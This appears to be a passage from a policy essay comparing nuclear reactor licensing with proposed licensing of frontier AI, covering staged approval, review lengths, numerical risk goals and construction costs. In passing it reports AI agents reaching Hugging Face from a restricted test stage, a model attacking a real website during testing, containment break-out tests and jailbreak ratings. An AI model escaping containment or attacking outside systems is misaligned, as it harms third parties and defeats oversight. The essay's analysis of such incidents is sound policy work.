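Sometimes the test equipment is faulty. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an October commentary, says that Irregular, an outside testing firm, traced its customers' disclosed incidents to one fault in one test scenario. In OpenAI's case, the name of a fictional target matched a real website, and the model attacked that site. The commentary recommends that testers record the configuration of every run, so that they can find the affected results if they discover a mistake months later. Nuclear plant staff already do something similar when they find that an instrument was badly calibrated, by checking the results that relied on it.

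### Licensing in stages

Supporters of licensing can answer that a regulator could grant approval in stages instead of settling everything before the first use. It could approve training on isolated computers, then use by the developer's staff, then by a few outside customers, and finally general release. At each stage the licence would specify what the company must measure and which results would stop it from going further. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's abilities from versions saved during training, to find out how predictable its progress is. Reactor operators do much the same when they raise the power in steps and compare each measurement with the prediction.

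OpenAI already works roughly this way, and its experience with the long-running model shows the advantage. Employees found failures that the tests had missed, and the company could withdraw the model before customers had it. A licence would add an outsider's decision at each step, so a company under pressure from competitors could not approve its own progress.

The early stages protect outsiders less than a reactor's low-power tests do. A newly started reactor has built up little of the radioactive material that makes an accident dangerous, but an AI model has its full abilities from the first day. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from what should have been the most restricted stage. The company now has its strongest models try to break out of its test environments, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*. A regulator would have to inspect that containment before the first stage began.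 Because publishing the weights is permanent, the regulator should also treat it as a separate and final stage.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, objects to the whole approach. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before it had deployed, or even built, a dangerous model. And developers might avoid difficult tests and outside releases for fear of what these would reveal, which would leave the public knowing less about what AI can do.

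These are good reasons not to make safety cases the only control. A development licence could require strong security from the start, which would partly address theft. Westover would prefer broad limits now, such as barring companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. Such a limit would be easier to check than a safety case, but it would apply equally to careful and careless developers.

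Westover's more serious objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Reviewers would then rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous models would be released with official approval. A supporter of licensing can reply that the burden of proof is on the applicant, so the regulator should refuse a licence unless the case is convincing. Westover expects that in practice it would not refuse. The Nimrod review gives him some support, since the people responsible for that safety case accepted a poor argument even though they had a familiar aircraft and established engineering methods.

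He also worries that regulators could treat companies inconsistently, because it is hard to write down what a good case looks like. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, since flexibility is the main advantage of safety cases. An AI regulator could reduce this inconsistency by setting fixed requirements for the few safeguards that an inspector can check directly, and letting companies argue for the rest in their safety cases.

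OpenAI's latest proposal shows how hard it is to set the thresholds for such stages. In late November, Altman and Brockman suggested that companies prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a specified level of ability. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, they would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, whereas an NRC reviewer can rerun an applicant's cooling calculation and compare the result with the 2,200°F limit.

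### What a review of 30 or 45 days could establish

Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks participating developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that officials choose these models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, using a classified threshold. Unlike a reactor applicant, a developer therefore cannot read the limit in advance, and the review might not cover other dangers. A compulsory review could run longer, for example 45 days.

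In 30 days, a competent team could repeat the developer's most important tests, try to get round its safeguards and confirm that the model on offer is the one the developer tested. It could check that the monitors work and that an automatic stop halts a run. It might also find an ability the developer missed. The team would have a good chance of catching a developer that had exaggerated its precautions.

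The team could not rule out rare failures. If it ran 1,000 copies of the model at once, each completing one task a day, it would have 30,000 results after 30 days. If none contained a serious failure, the team could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious failures was below about one in 10,000, provided the tasks resembled real use. At a rate just under that, customers running a million such tasks a day would see about 100 serious failures daily. A 45-day review with no serious failures would lower the bound to one in 15,000, or about 67 failures a day.

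Longer tasks make the problem worse. A model working on week-long projects could finish four in a row in 30 days and six in 45. The team could run more copies in parallel, but it could not learn what happens in the third month of continuous use. It would also have no time to write harder tasks and measure how long people take to complete them.

The extra 15 days therefore matter less than what the reviewers know on the first day. If they had followed the model through training and read its safety case while the developer was writing it, they could spend a month checking the final version and the weakest parts of the argument. Reviewers new to the model would spend much of that month learning how it worked. With good preparation, a 30-day review could be enough to justify letting a limited group use the model under close monitoring, but even 45 days would not be enough to justify publishing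 the weights of a model that might be dangerous.

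## Setting numerical limits on risk

A month of testing can show that serious failures are probably rarer than one in 10,000 tasks, but someone still has to decide whether that is rare enough. American regulators licensed reactors for about three decades before the NRC published numerical safety goals in 1986. During that time, they made cautious assumptions, required several layers of protection and judged plants safe without stating how much risk remained. Researchers and companies are now trying to set similar goals for AI.

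### The 1986 safety goals

Until 1975 nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of an American reactor, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh from the office of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission told the NRC to explain its safety philosophy better. The committee proposed trial numerical goals in 1980. The NRC's commissioners tested a set of goals for two years from 1983 and adopted the final policy in August 1986.

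The two goals are qualitative. The first is that people near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of generating electricity by competing methods, and should not add significantly to other risks. To measure progress towards these goals, the commissioners compared a plant's risks with those its neighbours already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a neighbour's risk of dying in an accident, and the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of dying of cancer.

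| | Death in an accident | Death from cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk to an American, per year | About 5 × 10^-4 (one in 2,000) | About 2 × 10^-3 (one in 500) |
| 0.1 percent of that risk | 5 × 10^-7 (one in 2 million) | 2 × 10^-6 (one in 500,000) |
| People the objective covers | The average person within a mile of the site | The average person within ten miles |

Suppose 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant. About 100 of them die of cancer in an ordinary year, so the objective allows the plant to cause an average of one extra cancer death every ten years. The NRC found in 1990 that a sample of plants did better than both objectives.

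The figure of 0.1 percent was a policy choice. Many in the industry thought 1 percent was more suitable. The commissioners wanted the risk to be so small that people would have no special concern about living near a plant. They added that a risk above 0.1 percent would not necessarily be significant.

The NRC's commissioners also had to choose which harms to count. The objectives cover deaths, so they give almost no weight to the loss of homes and farmland, which was one of Chernobyl's main harms. NRC staff considered a goal for contaminated land in 2000 but thought their methods of predicting contamination were too weak. After Fukushima, the commissioners again decided against one. The 1983 version also left out sabotage because the commissioners at the time saw no basis for measuring its risk. That omission matters for AI because many of the feared harms involve deliberate misuse of a model.

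### Targets for core damage and large releases

The health objectives are awkward to apply to a single plant, because the number of deaths depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore uses two intermediate targets that are easier to calculate. Serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (10^-4 per reactor-year). A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes the containment before people nearby have evacuated, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years (10^-5).

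The targets are linked to the health objectives by multiplying the frequency of an accident by the average person's chance of dying from it. If large early releases happen at 10^-5 per year, the average person within a mile can have at most a 5 percent chance of dying promptly in such a release, because 10^-5 × 0.05 = 5 × 10^-7, which is the health objective for prompt deaths. If core damage happens at 10^-4 per year, the average person within ten miles can have at most a 2 percent chance of dying of cancer as a result. NRC staff chose the release target by working backwards from existing risk studies in this way.

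Regulators first tried a guideline on large releases. The 1986 policy suggested that these should happen less than once in a million reactor-years but did not define "large". Staff spent several years on a definition, then gave up in 1993 after concluding that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent.

The 1983 trial version included the core damage figure, but the commissioners dropped it from the final policy. In 1990 they called it a very useful benchmark. They also accepted a target that containment in new designs should fail in no more than one core damage accident in ten, so that a plant could not rely only on preventing accidents. In 2001 they declined to add the targets for core damage and early release to the policy statement, which has not changed since 1986.

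### How an event tree multiplies frequencies

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates these frequencies. Engineers start with an event that could lead to an accident and ask at each step whether the next protection works. They draw the possible paths in a diagram called an event tree. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that path. The example below uses invented but plausible values for a plant that loses its outside electricity supply.

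| Step | Chance at this step | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses outside power | – | 0.02 (once in 50 years) |
| Both emergency generators fail | 0.005 | 10^-4 |
| Nobody restores power before the core overheats | 0.1 | 10^-5: core damage |
| The containment fails early | 0.05 | 5 × 10^-7: large early release |

This path would account for a tenth of the core damage target. In 1985 the advisory committee supported the principle that no single issue or accident should account for more than about a tenth of an objective. Engineers repeat the calculation for hundreds or thousands of paths, and the NRC compares the totals with the targets.

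Most of the difficulty lies in estimating numbers like the 0.005 probability that both generators fail. If each generator fails to start once in 50 attempts and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.0004. But a flood or a maintenance mistake can disable both, so the example assumes a value about 12 times higher. An analyst who overlooked these shared causes would underestimate the frequency of core damage, putting it at 8 × 10^-7 per year instead of 10^-5.

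### What the operating record can confirm

Operating experience alone cannot confirm a frequency as low as 10^-4 per reactor-year. Under the statistical rule of three, if something has not happened in n trials, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. To support a core damage frequency below 10^-4, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a core damage accident. The IAEA had counted 20,551 reactor-years of commercial operation worldwide by January 2026. The 415 reactors then operating would take about 72 years to accumulate 30,000 more. Confirming the early release target of 10^-5 would take more than 700 years.

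Counting only the three best-known accidents, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, the rate is three in 20,551 reactor-years, or about 1.5 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. Counting each of the three damaged reactors at Fukushima separately raises it to 2.4 × 10^-4. Both figures are above the NRC's target, but three accidents are too few to establish that the true rate is. The true worldwide rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 2,300 to one in 33,000 reactor-years, and the average combines Soviet reactors with very different American ones.

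Because nuclear accidents are rare, risk assessments rely on data from more common events. Plants have started their emergency generators many thousands of times, so engineers know fairly well how often one fails. They can estimate the frequency of an accident that has never happened by multiplying such observed rates. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether they have identified every path to an accident and the causes that several failures share.

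A licensed AI model would not have a long record or well-measured parts. If ten companies developed frontier models and the regulator counted each year at each company as one trial, 30,000 accident-free trials would take 3,000 years, and the models would have changed greatly long before then.

### What the NRC does with the numbers

The NRC does not license reactors on these numbers alone. A plant must comply with the regulations, including the analysis of design basis accidents, and the commissioners decide case by case whether it provides adequate protection. In 1990 they told the staff that risk estimates were still too uncertain to use the numerical objectives as licensing standards. They applauded the industry's proposal of a core damage target ten times stricter for its new designs but refused to make it a requirement.

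The numbers have influenced many other decisions. The staff use them to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough. When an owner asks to change its plant's approved safety basis based on risk estimates, the staff expect a plant above either target to propose only changes that do not increase the relevant risk. The targets also limit what the NRC can require. Before it can order an existing plant to add safety equipment beyond what adequate protection requires, it must show a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost, and the staff usually begin by estimating how much the equipment would reduce the risk of core damage. Critics of licensing complain that officials can always ask for one more study, and a stated level of acceptable risk would give an AI developer some grounds for refusing.

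Part 53 relies on risk estimates more than the older rules do, but it still sets a fixed limit for design basis accidents that does not depend on any estimate of probability. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) gives this limit as 25 rem over two hours at the plant's boundary, about 40 times the radiation an average American receives in a year. K&L Gates points out that the NRC does not require operators to demonstrate continuously that they are meeting their risk objectives.

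### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung ask whether AI companies should set limits of this kind. A risk threshold is the most risk allowed. For example, a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. The companies had instead defined capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for more protection or a halt if a model has them, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help.

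Koessler and her colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because people care about harm rather than capabilities themselves. But nobody can yet estimate risk reliably, whereas developers can at least test for capabilities. Koessler and her colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk they would accept, use that decision to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. They would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates improved, and they think regulators have a better claim than companies to set risk thresholds.

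The NRC's core damage target stands in for its health objectives in the same way. Its staff could calculate the connection because they had models of how radiation spreads and how much of it kills. An AI company has no comparable model when it says that a certain score on a hacking test corresponds to a one-percentage-point rise in the risk of a major attack, so its capability threshold may be much too strict or much too loose.

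An AI regulator also could not copy the figure of 0.1 percent, because few people live within a mile of a reactor but a model can affect everyone. If a single developer's models gave each of 340 million Americans an extra 5 × 10^-7 yearly chance of dying, the expected toll would be 170 deaths a year, perhaps as one disaster every thousand years that killed 170,000. A regulator that limited the risk to each person would also need a limit on the total risk. The advisory committee proposed one for reactors in 1980 and gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of prompt deaths to the power of 1.2. By that formula, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as nearly 4,000 deaths. The commissioners did not adopt it, but a regulator worried about AI catastrophes would have to decide whether to use something like it.

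The European Union has asked developers to state their own limits on risk but has not set a numerical one. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of specified dangers, define tiers of risk, and explain in advance which tiers they will accept. They must define the tiers by a model's abilities and may add risk estimates, in numbers or words. Two companies can therefore comply while accepting quite different levels of risk.

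Other researchers have tried to adapt the whole nuclear method to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes a framework in which assessors trace the steps from a feature of a model to a harm in society, put the likelihood and severity of each scenario into broad bands, and record their evidence and assumptions. Reactor studies mostly concern equipment and its operators, but an AI study must also cover effects on society and deal with systems that adapt to new settings and whose internal workings are hard to inspect. Broad bands suit this uncertainty better than a single figure, but they make it harder to check a model against a limit, because the limit may fall within a band.

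### The Frontier Model Forum's draft jailbreak rating

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft system for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

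Raters give a jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two measure severity, based on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of cyberattack it helps with. The other two measure likelihood, based on how much skill an attacker needs to use it and how hard it is to find. The raters then combine the scores into an overall rating from low to critical. The score for added ability limits this rating in both directions, so a jailbreak that only reproduces a service already for sale to criminals cannot get a high rating.

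The Forum's severity and likelihood correspond loosely to consequence and frequency in a reactor study, but the scores only rank jailbreaks. A jailbreak with a score of 3 is not three times as dangerous as one with a score of 1, and adding the scores does not give an expected number of attacks per year. The rating would help a company decide which of 20 jailbreaks to fix first, but a regulator could not use it to judge whether the model was safe enough with the other 19 still working.

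The baseline also changes as AI improves. A jailbreak rated 3 today might be rated 0 in 2028 because criminals could by then do the same thing with other tools. This makes sense for deciding which flaws to fix first, but if a licence depended on the rating, a model could keep its good score while the total danger from all models rose. The NRC's objectives also change, since they are fractions of ordinary death rates, but those rates change slowly.

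### An illustrative misuse event tree

An event tree for misuse could produce a frequency, which the Forum's rating does not. Suppose ten criminal groups a year try to use a particular model to cut off a city's water supply. Four things then have to go wrong for an attack to do serious harm. The numbers below are invented to show the method, and each of the four probabilities could be ten times too high or too low.

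| Branch | Best guess | Range | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group gets round the model's safeguards | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | Attempts by hired testers |
| The model supplies a skill the group lacked | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 | Trials on copies of utility networks |
| The group carries out the attack without being caught | 0.02 | 0.002 to 0.2 | Police records of similar crimes |
| The utility cannot restore supply before people are seriously harmed | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 | Emergency exercises and past outages |

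Multiplying the four best guesses gives a 10^-5 chance of success per attempt. At ten attempts a year, that is one successful attack in 10,000 years, the same as the NRC's target for core damage. If each guess could be ten times too high or too low, the rate could be anywhere from one attack in 100 million years to one a year.

The four guesses would probably not all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and each range covers the true value 95 percent of the time, the combined estimate is uncertain by a factor of about 100 in either direction, from one attack in a million years to one in 100 years. But the errors could easily share a cause. Testers who underestimate a model's ability may be too optimistic about the first two branches at once, much as a flood can disable both generators.

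The choice of average also matters. The NRC compares the mean of the possible values with its objectives, and the mean gives a lot of weight to the worst possibilities. With independent errors, the mean here is more than ten times the best estimate, so a model whose best estimate exactly met a limit of one in 10,000 would fail when judged by the mean.

Even if better testing could measure the first branch perfectly, the other three would still leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of about 50 in either direction. The last two branches depend on criminals, the police and the water company, which an AI developer knows little about.

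The tree is more useful for comparing options. If a new filter halves the chance that a group gets round the safeguards, it halves the final estimate, even if the other three numbers are wrong. A regulator could use this to decide whether the filter was worth its cost. Even this comparison assumes that criminals do not adapt. Unlike a failed pump, a group that cannot get round one model's safeguards may look for another route, such as an open-weight model. Saboteurs can adapt too, which makes the NRC's reluctance to put a number on sabotage understandable.

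### Estimates and personal judgements

Company heads have given much larger numbers. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as putting the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, and Elon Musk has put the chance that AI will end humanity at 10 or 20 percent. Neither figure comes with a list of steps, a time period or a precise definition of the outcome, and both concern the whole future of AI rather than a single model.

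Spreading Amodei's 25 percent evenly over 20 years would give about 1.4 percent a year, more than 100 times the NRC's core damage target. The comparison is of little use to a regulator, because core damage is not usually a catastrophe for the public and the result depends on the period chosen. Someone who thinks the 25 percent should be 2 percent cannot point to the step where Amodei went wrong, whereas an engineer who disputes a reactor's risk estimate can check the value used for generator failures against the plant's records.

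A personal judgement can still be well informed, and the misuse tree also consists largely of judgements. Dividing a forecast into steps lets a police officer correct one number and a water engineer another, without either needing an opinion about the future of AI, but it does not make the forecast accurate.

### Open assumptions or false precision

People who favour numerical limits think this openness is the limits' main benefit. A reviewer who calls a plant acceptably safe without a calculation is still accepting some level of risk, but nobody can see what it is or check whether the next plant gets the same treatment. In 1987 the advisory committee listed the weaknesses of risk assessment, including sparse data, poorly understood physics and the certainty that some accidents are missing from the analysis. It still concluded that the NRC and the industry would make more balanced and consistent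 decisions if they used the numbers.

Opponents reply that a precise-looking estimate can hide how little anybody knows. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has often criticised the NRC, gives the example of the Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants in Tennessee, which have the same Westinghouse design and owner. In the original calculations, an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar than at Sequoyah, but a recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. The group also says that a backup shutdown system in General Electric plants has been much less reliable in practice than predicted. If estimates for two plants of one design can change that much, estimates for a new AI model will be worse.

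Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different uses of the numbers. The Watts Bar example is a good reason not to pass or fail a plant by comparing its risk estimate with a numerical limit, but a weaker reason not to calculate the estimate, since comparing the two plants' estimates revealed that something was wrong.

An AI risk estimate should also not be the sole test for a licence because the applicant would have a strong interest in the answer. It could make its model look 16 times safer by halving the value for each branch of the misuse tree, and no reviewer could call any single choice unreasonable. The NRC reduces this problem in its cooling calculations by prescribing some of the assumptions. An AI regulator could similarly publish its own figures for the parts of the estimate that are the same for every developer, such as the number of criminal groups and the strength of water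 companies' defences. Each applicant would then estimate only the parts it can test and give a range for each. It would also have to meet fixed requirements, such as for the security of its weights, whatever its total risk estimate.

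## Whether licensing stalled nuclear power and would stall AI

The warning about nuclear regulation is that the NRC's reviews and changing rules ended reactor construction in the United States, and that a licensing agency would hold back AI in the same way. The second claim could be wrong even if the first is right, because a delay that ruins a construction project may do much less harm to a company that sells copies of software.

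### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

The timing appears to support critics who say licensing stalled nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975. According to President Trump's May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed. Only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

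The market for new power stations collapsed in the same years. American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year in the 1960s, doubling every ten years, and utilities ordered reactors to match. After the 1973 oil shock, growth fell to between 2 and 3 percent, and at 2.5 percent demand takes 28 years to double. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors and finished none of those they ordered between 1975 and 1978. They also cancelled many coal plants, which the NRC does not regulate.

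High interest rates made matters worse. Suppose a reactor costs $6 billion in labour and materials, and its owner borrows the money in equal yearly amounts during construction. Ignoring inflation in construction prices, the owner would owe these totals on the day the plant opened:

| Construction time | At 5 percent interest | At 12 percent interest |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $7.0 billion | $8.6 billion |
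| Twelve years | $8.2 billion | $12.8 billion |

Doubling the construction time adds $1.2 billion at the lower rate and $4.2 billion at the higher one. A rule that delayed a plant therefore added far more to its cost around 1980, when American banks' prime lending rate passed 20 percent, than it would have in the 1960s. Because the cost of a delay depends on the interest rate, nobody can neatly divide the blame between regulators and interest rates.

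### What made American reactors expensive

Regulation did add to costs. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a strong supporter of nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that new requirements during the 1970s raised the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41 percent, the concrete by 27 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Regulators also applied new requirements to plants already under construction, so builders had to redesign systems they had started to install and sometimes tear out finished work, while interest accumulated on what they had already spent.

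Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, looked for the same rise in other countries. All three worked at the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group. They collected costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea, or 58 percent of all reactors ever built. They used overnight cost, which leaves out interest, as if the plant were built in one night.

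Among American reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the Three Mile Island accident, costs rose from under $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to roughly $2,000, in 2010 dollars. Those finished after the accident cost between $1,800 and $11,000. French costs rose much more slowly, and South Korean costs fell by about half over nearly four decades. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear technology. They did not measure regulation, so their study shows that the American increase was unusual but not what caused it.

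In a hostile reply, Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler (2017) objected that overnight cost excludes the interest that builds up during long delays, which is a large part of what owners pay, and that small early demonstration reactors made costs seem to fall. They also doubted the Korean figures, which no independent party had audited. Overnight cost is a reasonable way to compare countries with different interest rates, but it leaves out much of the harm a slow regulator could do.

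Another weakness of the Korean record as a model is that some of Korea's savings may have come from checking too little. In 2012 and 2013 investigators there found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and the operator had to shut several reactors to replace them. Standard designs and experienced builders probably account for more of the savings, because Korea built many similar plants in succession with largely the same companies.

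*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020), by Philip Eash-Gates, Magdalena Klemun and colleagues, traced how the cost of each component of US nuclear plants changed over time. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, rather than reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that. Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Later plants of a given design usually cost more than the first.

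A critic of the NRC can reply that regulation causes some of the soft costs. A company hires supervisors and engineers partly to produce the records that inspectors demand, and workers are less productive when they have to wait for an inspection. Eash-Gates and his colleagues could count the supervisors, but cost accounts rarely show whether a supervisor was there because of the NRC or because the site was badly run. The study is good evidence that regulation did not cause all of the costs, but it does not show how much of the total regulation caused.

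### Licences that nobody used

Other countries licensed reactors and went on building them. France started a large programme in 1974 and had more than 50 reactors within about 20 years. China, whose nuclear safety agency issues both construction and operating licences, has connected more reactors to the grid this century than any other country. In both countries the state owned the main companies, chose a few designs and planned for steady growth in demand. French officials and engineers also settled many safety questions between themselves, with less public argument than in American hearings. Licensing alone therefore does not stop construction, although the way the United States licensed reactors may have contributed to the stall there.

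Countries that stopped building for a long time had similar trouble when they resumed. France began its Flamanville 3 reactor in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, about 12 years late and at four times the first cost estimate. Finland took from 2005 to 2023 to build Olkiluoto 3. Regulators contributed to some of these delays, but so did faulty welds, poor concrete and suppliers with little recent practice.

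The strongest evidence against the simple claim that licensing stalled nuclear power comes from the United States after 2010. Broadband Breakfast cites a count by the American Action Forum, a centre-right policy group, of only two nuclear plants approved under the old framework since 1989. But the NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors between 2012 and 2018. The Forum's count matches only the two that their owners completed, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Owners abandoned another two in South Carolina in 2017 after spending about $9 billion, and shelved the other ten.

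The NRC took about four years to review the Vogtle application. The company and its contractors then took more than a decade to build the reactors, which cost over $30 billion, more than twice the original estimate. They had started building before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Power Magazine reports that the NRC now thinks some of the design changes it had to approve during construction may not have mattered for safety, so regulation was one of several causes of delay.

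Critics can still argue that slow licensing mattered for the ten reactors that nobody built. The utility behind Florida's Levy County project applied in 2008 and got its licence in 2016. By then fracking had made natural gas cheap, and the owner had given up on the project. A two-year review might have let construction begin before the market changed. The owner might then have built a useful plant, or lost billions as the South Carolina companies did.

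Regulation probably raised the cost of American reactors substantially in the 1970s and 1980s, especially where rules changed during construction. But companies also lacked customers, cheap financing and competent builders, and they left many licences unused, so it is too strong to say that licensing stopped nuclear power.

### The cost of not building

Not building a reactor can lead to more deaths from fossil fuels. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen (2013), climate scientists at NASA and Columbia University, estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* that nuclear electricity prevented 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, mostly coal, would otherwise have generated that electricity, then multiplied the amount by the deaths per unit that those fuels cause through air pollution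 and accidents.

That figure measures the benefit of existing reactors, but their method can also roughly estimate the benefit lost when a reactor isn't built. They used rates of about 28.7 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal and 2.8 for gas. A large reactor produces nearly eight terawatt-hours a year, enough to prevent about 225 deaths annually if it replaced coal but only about 22 if it replaced gas. The rates come from studies of European power stations, and modern American coal plants pollute less than many of those did.

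Cancelling 100 large reactors that would have run for 30 years could therefore have led to between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand deaths. That range covers all the cancellations, however many of them regulation caused. Even a small share of the upper figure would exceed Chernobyl's likely death toll. Critics are right that a regulator that considers only accidents ignores a large part of what is at stake.

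### NuScale's certification

The best-documented recent review is that of NuScale Power, an Oregon company that asked the NRC to certify a small reactor module that could be built in a factory and cooled without pumps. NuScale applied at the end of 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 and finished its technical review in August 2020, about 42 months later. The agency then had to turn its approval into a regulation, so the certification did not take effect until February 2023.

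NuScale says it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application, which ran to about 12,000 pages. It also gave NRC auditors access to some two million pages of supporting documents. The money paid for much of the design and testing that any careful company would have done anyway, so the total does not measure the cost of regulation alone.

Nobody has built the module that the NRC certified. During the review, NuScale found that it could raise the module's output from 50 megawatts to 77, and applied again for the larger version. The NRC approved that design in May 2025, in under two years. NuScale's first customer, a group of Utah utilities, had already cancelled its project in November 2023, after the expected price of the electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

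NuScale's experience supports the critics on cost and delay, and it is a small example of a product changing faster than regulators could approve it. But the customer left because of the cost of building the plant, after the design had received its certificate.

### Review times and the life of a model

A 42-month review is about 6 percent of the 60 years that a reactor may run. Frontier models go out of date much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that models spend a median of about seven weeks at the top of its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have each estimated that the length of task a model can complete doubles roughly every four months.

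| Length of review | Number of seven-week spells at the top | Doublings of task length | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 45 days | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 times |
| 18 months | 11 | 4.5 | 23 times |
| 42 months | 26 | 10.5 | About 1,450 times |

If OpenAI had submitted GPT-4 for a 42-month review on the day it released the model in March 2023, the review would have ended in September 2026. By then, about 26 newer models would have led the index if companies had kept developing at the usual pace. At the start of such a review, the best model might manage tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By the end, if the trend held, developers would have models that could do about eight months of full-time work. The trend might not hold, since METR cannot reliably measure tasks longer than about 16 hours. But even if progress were ten times slower than the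 table implies, a review this long would make a licensing scheme useful only for stopping releases.

The NRC's new, faster timetable, which under Trump's order allows 18 months for a new reactor, would also be far too slow for AI. By Epoch's measure, models approved on that timetable would be 11 generations behind the best.

A 45-day review would take up most of the seven weeks a model stays in first place, but companies keep selling the model long after that, so the delay is a much smaller share of its commercial life. If every developer had to wait 45 days, they would still release their models in the same order, and customers would get each one about six weeks later. A company would lose its time in first place only if its rivals were exempt, for example because they were abroad.

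Part of the wait would also overlap with work that companies already do. OpenAI spent about six months improving and testing GPT-4 before releasing it. If a developer's own final tests take 30 days and the regulator can review the model at the same time, a 45-day review would delay the release by 15 days.

### Delay to release, internal use and training

The calculation so far assumes that the regulator delays only the public release, so the developer could keep using the model internally and start training the next one. The task length of the models available to customers would still grow eightfold in a year, but each model would reach them 45 days later than without a review.

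A ban on using a new model internally until it is approved would slow AI development more, because companies now use their best models to develop better ones. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's progress to AI. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much more the new model helps researchers than the previous one, which they could still use.

Reviews before training slow a developer the most, because each one delays everything that follows. Suppose a developer starts a new model every four months, each model doubles the length of the tasks AI can complete, and the developer makes no progress while waiting for a review. Without reviews, task length grows eightfold in a year. With a 45-day wait before each training run, the cycle takes about 167 days instead of 122, and task length grows about 4.6 times. The developer also falls about 100 days further behind an unregulated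 rival each year. At that rate, the American lead over China, which David Sacks estimated at six to nine months, would be gone in two or three years.

This calculation is pessimistic, because a developer could submit its next training plan while testing the last model, and much of the work between runs does not need permission. Still, a licence for release alone would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, so the licence most useful for safety would also slow progress the most.

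Licensing the company, with conditions on its most dangerous projects, would avoid most of the repeated delay because the company would not need a new permission for each run. But the regulator would have to trust the company more between inspections than if it approved every run.

### Copies and construction projects

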